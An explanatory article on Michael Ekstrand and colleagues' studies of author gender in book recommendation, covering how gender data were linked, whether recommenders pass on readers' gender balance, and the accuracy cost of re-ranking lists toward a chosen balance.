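# Michael Ekstrand's research on author gender in book recommendation

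## What did the research ask, and how did it establish authors' gender?

Michael Ekstrand, then a computer scientist at Boise State University, and several colleagues studied how book recommendation systems respond to authors' gender. A recommendation system, or recommender, selects items from a large catalogue that a particular person may like. Bookshops such as Amazon and reading sites such as Goodreads use recommenders to suggest books to readers. The researchers measured the share of books by women in library catalogues, in the books that readers rate, and in the lists that recommenders generate from those ratings. The work has three versions, all titled *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*: a conference paper by Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), a preprint of a longer version by Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), and a journal article by Ekstrand and Kluver (2021).

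### Recommenders and fairness to authors

All the recommenders in the study use collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in what many users have rated or consumed, without using the items' content. If people who liked one crime novel also tended to like a second, the system recommends the second to a reader who knows only the first. The method uses no information about the author, but its recommendations can still reflect differences in how groups behave. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, gives the example of a job site where men click more optimistically on high-paying posts. A system that learns from those clicks could show men better-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified women.

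Such systems learn from two kinds of data. Explicit feedback is the ratings that users give, such as four stars out of five. Implicit feedback records only that a user read, bought, shelved or rated a book, so a one-star rating counts as much as a five-star one. A user's profile is the set of books they have rated or otherwise interacted with. Ekstrand and his colleagues ran their experiments on both kinds of data, since gender could affect which books people pick up and how highly they rate them.

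Burke's main contribution was to ask whether a recommender should be fair to the consumers who receive recommendations, to the providers who offer the recommended items and gain when a consumer chooses them, or to both. A bank that recommends only its own credit cards has no outside providers to consider, so it can be unfair only to consumers. On Kiva, a site where members lend money interest-free to small entrepreneurs, the lenders get no direct benefit, so fairness concerns how capital is distributed among borrowers. A job site may have to be fair to both sides. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) later classified work in the field by which side it considered and found that the large majority considered only one.

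Authors are providers, so the book research is about provider fairness. Its basic measure is author-gender balance, the share of known-gender books in a profile or list that are by women. A book counts as known-gender if the linked library data lists its first author as male or female. Burke warned that a system can make every list diverse by recommending the same "diverse" items to everyone, which does little for other providers. For example, a recommender that sent the same few women novelists to every reader would score as balanced, but most women writers would gain nothing. Ekstrand and Kluver measured the make-up of lists because they wanted to capture representation as readers encounter it. Other researchers measure how much exposure each provider receives, which can give a different result.

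### The questions

VIDA, an American organisation for women in the literary arts, and its Canadian counterpart CWILA count books and book reviews to see how women and non-binary writers fare. Ekstrand and colleagues asked whether recommenders are "a help, a hindrance, or a neutral conduit" for such efforts to improve representation in publishing. In the preprint, Ekstrand and Kluver considered a writer whose first book has just come out. The recommender may help the book find its audience, or it may favour well-known authors and become another obstacle. They also considered readers, whose ideas about who writes books come partly from what a site displays.

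The research questions, in plain terms, are these:

1. What share of the books in library catalogues are by women?
2. What share of the books in readers' profiles are by women?
3. What share of the books in recommendation lists are by women?
4. How far does the balance of an individual's profile reappear in that individual's recommendations?
5. How much accuracy does a recommender lose when someone adjusts its lists to reach a chosen balance?

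The fifth question is new in the extended version. On the fourth, Ekstrand and his colleagues broadly expected a system that learns from lopsided data to give lopsided results. They treated the details as open because earlier work by Channamsetty and Ekstrand had shown that recommenders do not reproduce every pattern in their data.

Ekstrand and colleagues declined to say what the right balance would be, writing that they lacked the data to tell whether the shares they observed amounted to under- or over-representation. Ekstrand and Kluver kept that position in the preprint but added one normative claim, that researchers and practitioners should care how their systems interact with such issues. Declining to set a target is defensible, but it makes the comparison figures very important. A list in which 40% of the authors are women can then be judged only as higher or lower than a catalogue,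 a body of ratings or the reader's own profile, so errors in those figures distort the result.

### What changed between the versions

The 2018 paper uses two public data sets: about 1.1 million interactions from some 105,000 users of BookCrossing, a reading community, and 22.5 million ratings from 8 million Amazon customers. The preprint adds 189 million interactions from 870,000 Goodreads users. The average is about 3 books per person on Amazon, 11 on BookCrossing and 217 on Goodreads.

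The algorithms also changed between the two versions. Both versions test two "nearest-neighbour" methods, one that looks for readers with similar histories and one that looks for books with similar readerships. In 2018 Ekstrand and colleagues also tested two factorisation methods, FunkSVD and hierarchical Poisson factorisation, which compress the huge table of readers and books into a few numbers per reader and per book and predict from those. For the extended version, Ekstrand and Kluver replaced both with Bayesian personalised ranking, which learns to rank books a reader has interacted with above the others, and a factorisation model fitted by alternating least squares. Where the two versions' factorisation results differ, the cause may be the method as easily as the data.

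The preprint carries a notice against citing it after October 1, 2020, and its summary of findings still mentions Poisson factorisation, which the new experiments no longer used. The journal article came out online on March 31, 2021. Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) released the scripts that reproduce it.

### From a rating to an author's gender

Rating data don't include authors' gender, so the researchers had to link several sources. Each rating identifies its book by ISBN, the number assigned to each edition. Ekstrand and colleagues looked up these ISBNs in two open catalogues, Open Library and the Library of Congress records.

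The hardback, paperback and reissue of a book have different ISBNs, but the researchers wanted to treat them as one work. They built a graph of ISBNs and catalogue records, linking each record to every ISBN it lists, and counted each connected component (a group joined by a chain of links) as one book. If one record lists a novel's hardback and paperback, and another lists the paperback and the reissue, all three editions count as one book because both records link to the paperback. When a reader had rated more than one edition, which affected fewer than 1% of ratings, the researchers used the median of that reader's ratings for the book.

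Merging of this sort depends on clean catalogue entries, but some ISBN fields at the Library of Congress contain cover prices and other stray text. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore searched the fields for any run of 10 or 13 digits. To find as many matches as possible, they did not validate the check digit, the last character of an ISBN, which is there to catch typing errors. As a result, a mistyped number that happens to belong to another book will merge two works into one.

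The last link, from author to gender, uses the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), which pools the "authority records" where libraries around the world list an author's name, variant spellings and, in many cases, gender. The catalogues and VIAF share no identifiers, so the researchers matched by name. They cleaned up punctuation, allowed for both "Last, First" and "First Last", and collected every VIAF record with a name that matched the book's first author. If all the records that stated a gender agreed, the researchers assigned that gender to the book. If the records contradicted each other, they coded it "ambiguous".

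The rule has two weaknesses. It ignores co-authors after the first. Also, when two people share a name and VIAF records a gender for only one of them, the rule assigns the book that gender even if the other person wrote it, and no conflicting record marks the case as ambiguous. Ekstrand and Kluver thought namesakes of different genders were unlikely to be common. Ambiguous cases make up less than 2.5% of rated books in their data, which partly supports this view, but that figure doesn't include errors that went undetected.

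### How much is missing

In 2018 the chain held for about 75% of BookCrossing ratings but only about 35% of Amazon ratings. Counted by book, Amazon coverage was lower still, at 27%. In the preprint Ekstrand and Kluver show where the losses occur, as a percentage of all books in each data set:

| Data set | No catalogue record | No author listed | Author not in VIAF | Gender unknown | Ambiguous | Male | Female |
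|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | – | 15.6 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| Amazon | 46.2 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| BookCrossing (all interactions) | 16.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 13.0 | 2.1 | 34.3 | 23.6 |
| Goodreads (all interactions) | – | 53.3 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 13.2 |

The Amazon data loses nearly half its books at the first step. Amazon uses ISBNs only for books that have them, so an item without one can't be matched. The Goodreads figure probably reflects the same problem, though it looks different. Goodreads supplies a record for every book, but the researchers used those records only as identifiers, so a book missing from the library catalogues appears as a book without an author.

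Low coverage could distort the estimate of women's share, because the unlinked books may differ from the rest. Ekstrand and Kluver say they cannot tell whether unlinked books are more often by women or by men. Of the known-gender books on Amazon in 2018, 29.5% were by women. If women wrote 40% of the remaining books, the true share for the whole data set would be about 37%; if they wrote 20%, it would be about 23%. Either is plausible, since library catalogues may be thin in genres where women dominate, or in self-published work of every kind, and the direction of the error depends on which books are missing.

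### The share of books by women

With that reservation, the baseline figures for known-gender books look like this:

| Data set | Books by women, 2018 | Ratings of books by women, 2018 | Books by women, preprint | Ratings of books by women, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | 29.2% as printed, 22.6% from the counts | – | 22.7% | – |
| Amazon | 29.5% | 36.2% | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| BookCrossing | 39.9% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
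| Goodreads | – | – | 37.7% | 48.2% |

The printed 29.2% in the first cell appears to be a mistake. Ekstrand and colleagues report 2,567,646 books at the Library of Congress whose authors' gender is known, of which 580,719, or 22.6%, are by women. Dividing the number of books by women by the 1,986,927 books by men gives 29.2%. The same figure appears again in the paper's results, while the other percentages in its tables agree with their counts. The preprint has 22.7%.

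The error affects the argument because the Library of Congress serves as a rough baseline for all published books. Amazon's share of women, 29.5%, is practically the same as the paper's baseline of 29.2%, and the 2018 paper describes Amazon as closer to the baseline than BookCrossing. But Amazon's share is about seven percentage points above the corrected baseline of 22.6%. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that women, if under-represented among published authors, are less so among the books people rate. It also reverses a smaller point. The paper says the share of women falls to 23.7% when all the catalogue data is included, whereas the counts show a slight rise.

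In every data set, women's share of ratings is higher than their share of titles, so the average book by a woman attracts more ratings than the average book by a man. The preprint's figures imply about one and a half times as many interactions per book on Goodreads, which brings the site's interactions close to parity. It is harder to say how much of the difference from the Library of Congress reflects readers' preferences. A national library holds old and specialised works that hardly anyone rates online, so period and genre could account for a good part of the difference.

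### Male, female or unknown

The most serious objection to the data is that they record only two genders. The format for library authority records has a gender field (375) that allows an open vocabulary and start and end dates for an identity, but VIAF's entries use only "male", "female" or "unknown". Ekstrand and colleagues concede that the data leave out or misgender gender minorities, and they call this a significant problem. They argue that imperfect data still allow progress if researchers are frank about the defects, and that others can reuse the design when richer data become available.

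Ekstrand and Kluver reject guessing gender from names or photographs as reductive and liable to reinforce stereotypes, and they note that face-based systems are less accurate for people with darker skin. *Author Genders*, a methodology page on Ben Schmidt's website, describes one way to guess from names. It compares the first names of first authors in Open Library with samples of the 1910 and 1920 US censuses. If more than 97% of the people with a given name were of one gender, the author is assigned that gender. This takes little effort and covers a great many books. Ekstrand and Kluver preferred library records partly because in 2016 the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC), an international cataloguing body, told cataloguers not to assume gender from names or pictures. They were to rely on explicit statements, or on the pronouns in an official source such as the biography on a book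 jacket. That is a better basis than census data, but VIAF gathers records from many libraries, some of them older than the guidance, and some cataloguers may not have followed it.

Ekstrand later took the criticism further in *Much Ado About Gender*, a review he co-wrote (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023). It examined 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021. Of the 73 that used a gender variable, 62 treated gender as binary without comment, and none had a category that affirmed non-binary identities. The review places the 2018 book paper among the few that acknowledged the problem but still used two categories. Its stronger criticism is of methods that can only handle two genders, which it advises against even where only binary data exist. Both versions of the book study use such a method, because their statistical model depends on a single proportion, women out of women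 plus men. A third category does not fit into one proportion, so adding one would require a new measure as well as better records. Pinney and colleagues still regard audits of this kind as a relatively good use of gender data, unlike systems that predict a user's gender or personalise by it.

They point to a fair-ranking task at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, as a model. The task's organisers started with more than 20 gender identities in Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia, and reduced them to male, female, a third category and unknown. They counted trans men as men and trans women as women, which keeps the groups large enough to analyse but can hide discrimination against trans people in particular.

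In 2019 Ekstrand and Kluver hoped for fuller gender data and expected new exports from the Library of Congress to provide it, but the library data have since moved in the opposite direction. Librarians were already asking whether the gender field should exist. Thompson, in *More Than a Name*, examined the records of authors who identify as trans and found that describing creators in such detail was problematic for them. In April 2022 the PCC reversed its advice and told cataloguers to stop recording gender in field 375. According to the final report of the PCC Task Group on Gender (2025), the Library of Congress and the library network OCLC had confirmed by August 14, 2025 that the field had been removed from all existing name authority records in the programme, and that new records containing it would be rejected.

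Anyone who repeats the linking on current records will therefore find less gender data. Older copies of the data survive, and libraries outside the programme may still record gender. Wikidata is the other obvious source, but the PCC Task Group on Gender notes that Wikidata now marks "sex or gender" as a property that may violate privacy and should be filled in only if the information is widely known or the person has stated it openly.

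## Do recommenders pass on the balance of men and women in a reader's history?

Ekstrand and colleagues sampled 1,000 users from each data set, all of whom had rated at least five books whose author's gender was known. They trained every algorithm on the whole data set, generated 50 recommendations for each sampled user, and compared the balance of male and female authors in each list with the balance among the books that user had rated.

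They did this once with the rating values (explicit feedback) and once without (implicit feedback). For Amazon, they used the same 1,000 users in both runs. Many BookCrossing entries have no rating value, so the researchers drew a separate sample of users for each run there, which makes the two runs harder to compare. They treated each profile as a single set of books, without dates, whereas Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, trained recommenders on successive periods of Goodreads data.

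### The algorithms

The user-based nearest-neighbour method recommends books that readers with similar histories read or rated highly, while the item-based one recommends books whose readerships resemble those of the books already in the profile. Matrix factorisation represents each reader and each book with a few numbers. It adjusts these until multiplying a reader's numbers by a book's gives a result close to the known rating, then scores unread books the same way.

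Hierarchical Poisson factorisation also multiplies such numbers, but it keeps them positive, treats each interaction as a count, and allows for very active readers and very popular books. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), from the later version, repeatedly pairs a book from a reader's history with one from outside it and adjusts the numbers so that the first scores higher.

### Estimating a reader's balance

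Suppose one reader has 2 books by women out of 5, and another has 20 out of 50. In both profiles, 40% of the books are by women, but the longer one is much better evidence of what the reader tends to read. Someone who picks a woman's book 60% of the time has almost a one in three chance of ending up with 2 or fewer in 5, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of ending up with 20 or fewer in 50.

The researchers therefore used a statistical model that accounts for the length of each profile. It works in log-odds, or logits, which are the natural logarithm of the number of books by women for every book by a man. The log-odds are 0 for an even balance, −1.39 if women wrote 20% of the books, and +1.39 if they wrote 80%. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line or bell curve fitted to them never produces a share below 0 or above 100%.

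For a reader with n known-gender books, of which y are by women, the model is:

- y ~ Binomial(n, θ)
- logit(θ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats each book as a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "woman" with probability θ, the reader's underlying balance. The second line assumes that readers' balances, in log-odds, follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because the model estimates all the readers together, it moves the estimate for someone whose five books are all by women from 100% towards the average of all readers. It would move an estimate based on fifty out of fifty much less. The model is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best guess.

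### What readers' profiles look like

In the 2018 paper, the average reader's profile was 41% books by women on BookCrossing and 37% on Amazon. In the preprint, Ekstrand and Kluver report 45% for Goodreads, 41% for BookCrossing and 39% for Amazon. These averages count every reader equally, so they may differ from the shares of all ratings, where heavy readers count more.

Readers vary widely around the averages. The 2018 estimates of μ and σ imply that about two thirds of readers have an underlying balance between 19% and 65% women on BookCrossing, and between 7% and 72% on Amazon. The estimates also imply that about a third of readers on each site read more women than men. A recommender that gave everyone a list with the average balance would therefore fit few readers well.

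### From profile to list

To measure propagation, Ekstrand and colleagues added a regression for each algorithm:

logit(list balance) = b + s × logit(profile balance) + error

The slope s measures how strongly the balance of the list follows the balance of the profile. With a slope of 0, the reader's history makes no difference to the balance of the list. With a slope of 1 and an intercept b of 0, lists match the balance of profiles on average, and a slope above 1 would mean that they exaggerate readers' leanings. The intercept gives the skew for a reader with an evenly balanced profile, because the logit of an even balance is 0. If b is negative, that reader gets more books by men than by women.

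Item-based nearest neighbours on Amazon, with implicit feedback, had an intercept of 0.094 and a slope of 0.863. If 20% of the authors in a reader's profile are women, the predicted log-odds are 0.094 + 0.863 × (−1.39), or about −1.10, which corresponds to a typical list with 25% women. A reader with 80% women also typically gets about 78%. Individual lists vary a good deal. Given the error term, about a third of readers with a 20% profile would get a list with less than 12% or more than 45% women.

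Matrix factorisation on BookCrossing with implicit feedback had an intercept of −1.718 and a slope of 0.013. Because the slope is so close to zero, about 15% of the recommended authors are women, whatever the balance of men and women in the reader's history.

The table gives the average share of women in the 2018 lists, with the slope in brackets:

| | BookCrossing, implicit | BookCrossing, explicit | Amazon, implicit | Amazon, explicit |
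|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile | 41.0% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| User-based | 39.9% (0.66) | 43.5% (0.16) | 31.5% (0.69) | 36.7% (0.32) |
| Item-based | 46.5% (0.66) | 34.8% (0.13) | 35.1% (0.86) | 38.9% (0.44) |
| Matrix factorisation | 13.4% (0.01) | 33.4% (0.00) | 46.8% (0.01) | 41.8% (0.01) |
| Poisson factorisation | 37.2% (0.54) | 42.9% (0.30) | 37.4% (0.29) | 39.4% (0.14) |

Except for matrix factorisation, the algorithms produced lists whose average balance was within about six percentage points of the average profile's. But a recommender could match that average without passing on any individual reader's balance, by sending every reader the same list with 37% women. The algorithms differed in their slopes. With implicit feedback, both nearest-neighbour methods passed on much of a reader's balance.

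Ekstrand and colleagues describe Poisson factorisation as less responsive than the nearest-neighbour methods. This is true in three of the four columns, but on BookCrossing with explicit feedback it had the highest slope of all. They also report that the regression fits it poorly. Many of its lists seem to have much the same balance whatever the reader's profile, while the rest follow the profile, so a single line can't describe both groups well.

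### Why ratings pass on less than reading

Every slope in the table is lower with explicit feedback than with implicit. The Amazon figures are the better evidence because both types of feedback come from the same readers. With item-based recommendations from explicit feedback, the reader whose history is 20% women gets a list with about 27% women, and the reader whose history is 80% women gets about 56%. Their lists differ by 29 percentage points, compared with 53 when the algorithm ignores the rating values.

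The preprint shows the same pattern in more data and with a partly different set of algorithms. Most of its implicit-feedback slopes are above 0.5, while its explicit-feedback slopes are all fairly small. Its explicit-feedback intercepts are negative, as they were in 2018. For example, the 2018 figures for user-based recommendations on Amazon imply that a reader with an even balance of men and women would get only 36% women.

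The researchers don't settle why this happens, but two of their other results could help explain it. The first is that in 2018, women made up 22% of authors on a simple list of Amazon's highest-rated books, against 36% on a list of its most popular books. Explicit-feedback systems favour books with high predicted ratings, which needn't resemble what a person usually reads, so they could pull lists towards men.

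The low slopes with explicit feedback may have more to do with weak recommenders than with ratings themselves. Ekstrand and Kluver tested accuracy by hiding one book from each of 5,000 users' profiles and checking where it came in a list of 100 recommendations, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On Amazon, the user-based method averaged 0.050 with implicit feedback but only 0.0003 with explicit feedback. Recommendations that have so little to do with what people read can't reflect much of the gender balance of their reading.

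### The matrix factorisation result

The 2018 paper's figure of 13% women for matrix factorisation on BookCrossing reflects the balance of a few titles that nearly everyone was recommended, so it isn't evidence that the algorithm favours men. Matrix factorisation made 50 recommendations to each of 1,000 users, and filled those 50,000 places with only 140 different books. Item-based nearest neighbours used 21,282.

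On Amazon, the same method used 164 books, and 47% of its recommendations were by women, well above the share in the average profile. In their discussion, Ekstrand and colleagues write that the method consistently showed a much stronger bias towards men than the input data. Their figures support this for BookCrossing but not for Amazon, where, with both kinds of feedback, the lists had a larger share of books by women than the profiles did.

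They attribute the lack of personalisation to sparse data, since most readers have rated only a tiny fraction of the books, and they warn that the method also did badly on accuracy. FunkSVD, the version they used, probably made the problem worse because it learns to predict rating values, and implicit feedback has no differences in value to predict.

For the preprint, Ekstrand and Kluver used a matrix factorisation model designed for implicit feedback. It was fitted by alternating least squares, which repeatedly solves for the readers' numbers while holding the books' fixed, then does the reverse. On BookCrossing, the model was the most accurate of the four algorithms and recommended 5,926 different books. Its lists averaged 41% women authors, almost the same as the readers' profiles. The 2018 finding therefore doesn't apply to matrix factorisation in general.

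The problem returned with explicit feedback on BookCrossing, where the new model recommended only 69 different books, 29% of them by women on average. The researchers left it out of the propagation analysis because it didn't personalise at all. It was still more accurate than both nearest-neighbour methods on the same data, which suggests that none of them had learned much from BookCrossing's ratings.

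The preprint includes an outdated mention of Poisson factorisation. It also repeats the 2018 description of matrix factorisation as "largely oblivious" to readers' preferences, which doesn't fit its new implicit-feedback results. Its tables are a better guide than these passages to what the later work found.

### Do lists vary less than profiles?

Both the 2018 paper and the preprint state that, for every recommender, the balance of men and women varied less between recommendation lists than between reader profiles. If so, recommenders would make what people read more alike in this respect. The 2018 standard deviations fit this claim, except that item-based lists on Amazon with explicit feedback had a standard deviation of 33.6 percentage points, slightly above the 32.5 for profiles.

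The preprint has more exceptions. These are its averages for implicit feedback, with standard deviations in percentage points in brackets:

| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 39.4% (31.9) | 41.0% (25.3) | 44.8% (26.5) |
| User-based | 40.1% (27.1) | 39.3% (16.9) | 42.2% (26.0) |
| Item-based | 36.5% (30.5) | 45.4% (20.4) | 49.1% (23.8) |
| Alternating least squares | 39.8% (30.2) | 40.6% (19.0) | 43.7% (27.4) |
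| BPR | 38.3% (29.8) | 42.5% (26.9) | 44.6% (31.6) |

The gender balance of BPR's lists varied more than that of readers' profiles on both BookCrossing and Goodreads. On Goodreads, the standard deviation was 31.6 for BPR's lists and 26.5 for profiles, and lists from alternating least squares also varied slightly more than profiles. BPR either exaggerated readers' leanings or added variation unrelated to them, but the standard deviation alone doesn't show which.

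The comparison also favors the claim, because many profiles are short and chance alone spreads out their shares, just as five coin tosses often give four heads. With much of that noise removed, the model's estimates of the spread in readers' underlying balances are about 29 points on Amazon, 22 on BookCrossing and 26 on Goodreads. Six of the twelve combinations in the table exceed those figures. Chance also adds some variation to the lists, but usually less, because most lists have more books by authors of known gender than a five-book profile does.

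In the abstract of the journal article, Ekstrand and Kluver make a more limited claim, which fits the evidence better than the earlier statement. They write that common algorithms tend to propagate "at least some of each user's tendency", and that the algorithms differ in how strongly they do this and in how much the balance of their lists varies.

### Propagation and readers' choices

The regression has only one predictor, the balance of the profile, so the slope also includes the effect of anything correlated with that balance. A high slope therefore doesn't by itself show that people choose books by the author's gender and that recommenders learn the preference. Ekstrand and colleagues offer a version of this explanation as one interpretation of the nearest-neighbour results.

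Genre is the most obvious possible explanation for why a recommender would pass on this balance. A reader who loves romance may have read mostly women because women write most of the romances available. An item-based recommender finds other books with similar readerships. Those are mostly romances too, so the list has roughly the same share of books by women as the reader's history. This can happen even though the system has no data on authors' gender and the reader may never have thought about it.

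Other research confirms that reading patterns and author gender are linked, but leaves the cause open.

*Gender homophily in online book networks* covers millions of books on Amazon's American and British sites and links two books if many readers bought both. On a scale where 0 means the links are unrelated to gender and 1 means they only join authors of the same gender, the network scored about 0.4. Item-based recommenders use the same kind of overlap between readerships, so this clustering by gender helps explain how they can pass on a gender balance without any information about gender. But readers who stick to one genre could produce such clustering as easily as readers who prefer male or female authors.

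Thelwall (2017), in *Reader and author gender and genre in Goodreads*, notes that it was unclear whether readers' preferences for male or female authors hold within genres. To find out whether recommenders pass on a reader's balance of men and women within a genre, researchers would have to compare, for instance, the recommendations given to crime readers who mostly read women with those given to crime readers who mostly read men.

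The effect on which authors get recommended is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to change the balance. If genre accounts for most of the slope, moving a romance reader's list towards an even balance could mean recommending fewer romances. The recommender could change the mix of authors without changing the mix of genres if readers prefer authors of one gender within a genre.

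## Can the balance be changed without making recommendations worse?

In the extended version of the study, Ekstrand and Kluver changed the balance of men and women by re-ranking, which is reordering or filtering a finished recommendation list to meet an added condition. Re-ranking doesn't change the recommender, so a site can use it with any algorithm. They chose very simple methods to see what a site could achieve with little effort, and left more sophisticated ones to later work.

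### Three ways to re-rank a list

SingleEQ is designed to list equal numbers of books by men and by women. It goes through the original list once, from the top, and discards any book that would worsen the current imbalance. When the numbers are equal, it accepts the next book whoever wrote it, since otherwise the list could never grow.

GreedyEQ has the same aim, but after each choice it returns to the top of the original list and takes the highest-ranked remaining book that doesn't worsen the imbalance. This means it can still choose a book it skipped earlier. Both methods accept any book whose author's gender is unknown, because such a book can't affect the count.

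Suppose a recommender produces the list M1, M2, M3, F4, M5, F6, U7, F8. The letters stand for male, female and unknown, and the numbers give the original ranks. The first six places then look like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | M1 | M2 | M3 | F4 | M5 | F6 |
| SingleEQ | M1 | F4 | M5 | F6 | U7 | F8 |
| GreedyEQ | M1 | F4 | M2 | F6 | M3 | U7 |

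Both methods pick M1 first. The next book must be by a woman, so they skip M2 and M3 and pick F4. SingleEQ permanently drops M2 and M3, the books ranked second and third, so its next book by a man is M5. GreedyEQ returns to M2 and later to M3. It keeps five of the original top six books, whereas SingleEQ keeps four.

GreedyReflect works like GreedyEQ but aims for the balance of the reader's own profile. This is a form of calibration, the idea that the mix in a recommendation list should match the mix in the user's profile. Ekstrand and Kluver took the idea from a 2018 paper by Harald Steck. If women wrote 25% of the books in a reader's profile, the first four books in the example already match that share.

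Gender labels matter more in re-ranking than in an audit. A wrong label slightly distorts a percentage in an audit, but in a re-ranker it can push an author's book down the list or remove it. Authors without a label have an advantage, because the re-ranker never holds their books back. Ekstrand and Kluver acknowledge that the methods also do not account for non-binary authors.

### The cost in accuracy

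To measure the cost, the researchers repeated their hidden-book accuracy test on the re-ranked lists. The score is called mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1/N) × the sum over all users of 1/rank

N is the number of users (5,000), and rank is the hidden book's position in that user's list. A user whose hidden book doesn't appear adds 0.

In the example above, if the hidden book is M2, the reader's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with GreedyEQ and to 0 with SingleEQ. If it is F4, the score rises from 1/4 to 1/2 with either method. Re-ranking therefore improves the score for some readers and lowers it for others, and the reported loss is the net effect.

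The preprint gives these losses for recommenders trained on implicit feedback, as a percentage of the original MRR. Each range covers four algorithms, and the minus sign marks a small gain:

| | GreedyReflect | GreedyEQ | SingleEQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.1 to 2.3 | 2.9 to 7.5 | 4.4 to 13.0 |
| BookCrossing | 0.5 to 4.2 | 3.8 to 8.0 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Goodreads | −0.1 to 4.2 | 1.7 to 7.1 | 5.6 to 11.0 |

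Ekstrand and Kluver conclude that a site can reach arbitrary distributions, such as an equal balance, "with little loss in recommendation accuracy". That is fair for GreedyReflect and slightly overstated for GreedyEQ. It doesn't fit SingleEQ, which reduced accuracy by at least 10% in seven of the twelve combinations. But a site has little reason to use SingleEQ, since GreedyEQ aims for the same balance and lost less accuracy in all twelve.

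On Goodreads, GreedyEQ reduced the user-based recommender's MRR of 0.106 by 5.2%. Over 5,000 readers, that is equivalent to 27 hidden books dropping from first place off the list, although many smaller changes would make up the total.

The largest losses occurred with explicit feedback. User-based recommendations on Goodreads lost 44% of their MRR with SingleEQ and 23% with GreedyEQ, but gained 5% with GreedyReflect. Ekstrand and Kluver point out that the algorithms with the largest losses performed badly to begin with. The original MRR here was 0.000066, or a total of only 0.33 across all 5,000 readers, which is as much as one hidden book in third place would contribute. A single book dropping from fifth place to eighteenth would account for the whole 44% loss, so these percentages are almost useless for judging how much balancing worsens recommendations.

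Some of the large losses were in good recommenders. With implicit feedback on Goodreads, the user-based method and alternating least squares were the two most accurate recommenders in the study, and SingleEQ reduced the accuracy of each by about 10%.

The word "arbitrary" also goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers tested only two targets, an equal balance and the reader's own. Unadjusted lists with implicit feedback already averaged between 37% and 49% women authors, so an equal balance required only a moderate change on average. A target of 80% would probably reduce accuracy more. The averages also hide differences between readers. GreedyEQ would barely change a list with 45% women authors but would greatly change one with 10%, and the preprint doesn't report accuracy losses separately for readers with lists like the second.

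Missing gender labels may make re-ranking look less harmful to accuracy than it is. If half the books in a list have no gender label, the re-ranker constrains only the other half, and the balance of the whole list remains unknown. The researchers also found late in their work that they had run the re-rankers with an older gender file, which covered about 2% fewer books. They didn't expect this to affect the accuracy results much.

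### What hidden books can't measure

The test counts a recommendation as a success only if it is the one book the researchers hid. A book that the reader would have loved but never came across counts as a failure. This puts GreedyEQ at a disadvantage when it introduces a reader to unfamiliar authors. It also favours GreedyReflect, because the hidden book comes from the same reading history as the balance GreedyReflect tries to match.

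Ekstrand and Kluver suspect that the nearest-neighbour methods scored well on implicit feedback partly because they favour popular books. A popular book is more likely to be the hidden one, but the reader may not need a recommender to find it. A drop in MRR could therefore overstate the harm to readers. It could also understate the harm if readers find the rebalanced lists less relevant in ways that the rank of a single hidden book doesn't reflect.

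The test also does not show whether rebalancing would affect sales. Women writers gain from a rebalanced list only if readers notice the added books and choose some of them. To find out, a site would have to show the original lists to one randomly chosen group and the rebalanced lists to another, then compare what people bought, whether they finished it and how satisfied they were.

### Choosing a target

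Ekstrand and Kluver's experiment measures how aiming for a particular gender balance affects the quality of recommendations, but they decline to say what the right balance would be. A site has at least four options: an equal balance, the reader's own balance, the catalogue's balance, or no adjustment.

An equal balance gives books by men and women the same number of places on a recommendation list, whatever readers have chosen in the past. The main argument for it is that past choices may reflect unfair treatment. Weinberg and Kapelner (2022), in *Do book consumers discriminate against Black, female, or young authors?*, refer to marked evidence of gender and racial discrimination in publishing, which could affect which books reach readers. But an equal balance doesn't always help women, because many readers already read more women than men. For someone whose list of 50 would have included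 39 books by women, it cuts the number to 25.

Matching the reader's own balance reduces accuracy the least and respects what people read. The loss is small partly because recommenders that use implicit feedback already pass on much of that balance, so GreedyReflect has less to correct. But matching also preserves any skew in the profile. If 20% of the books in a reader's profile are by women, 20% of the recommended books will be too, and if the reader chooses from them without favoring either gender, the profile stays at 20%. *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* describes the wider danger that poorly designed algorithms can reinforce biases as users respond to recommendations and the system learns from their responses.

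Whether a skewed profile deserves this protection depends on how it arose. People in publishing see a strong tendency for readers to read books by authors of their own gender, but the cause is unclear, according to Bologna, Lundberg and Wilkens (2025) in *Causal Effect of Character Gender on Readers’ Preferences*. One theory is that men avoid books with female protagonists. In their randomised survey experiment with 3,000 participants, the protagonist's gender had almost no effect on readers' preferences. This weakens this taste-based explanation, but genre and the author's own gender remain possible causes.

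Calibration can also reduce the number of books by women that a site recommends. Item-based recommendation lists on Goodreads had a larger share of books by women than readers' profiles did, so matching each list to its reader's profile would lower that share.

A recommender could match the catalogue's balance, recommending books by men and women in proportion to their numbers in the catalogue, regardless of past popularity. Choosing the catalogue is difficult because the target depends on it. In a list of 50 books whose author's gender is known, women's 22.7% share of books in the Library of Congress would mean about 11 by women, while their 37.7% share of titles on Goodreads would mean about 19. Both are below the 24 that would match women's share of Goodreads interactions. A catalogue target would also carry over any discrimination that kept women from being published.

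Leaving the lists alone avoids acting on incomplete gender data, and the unadjusted lists were the most accurate in almost every test with implicit feedback. But a site that never considers gender still affects the balance when it chooses an algorithm. On Goodreads, the same sample of readers got lists averaging 42% women authors from the user-based method and 49% from the item-based one.

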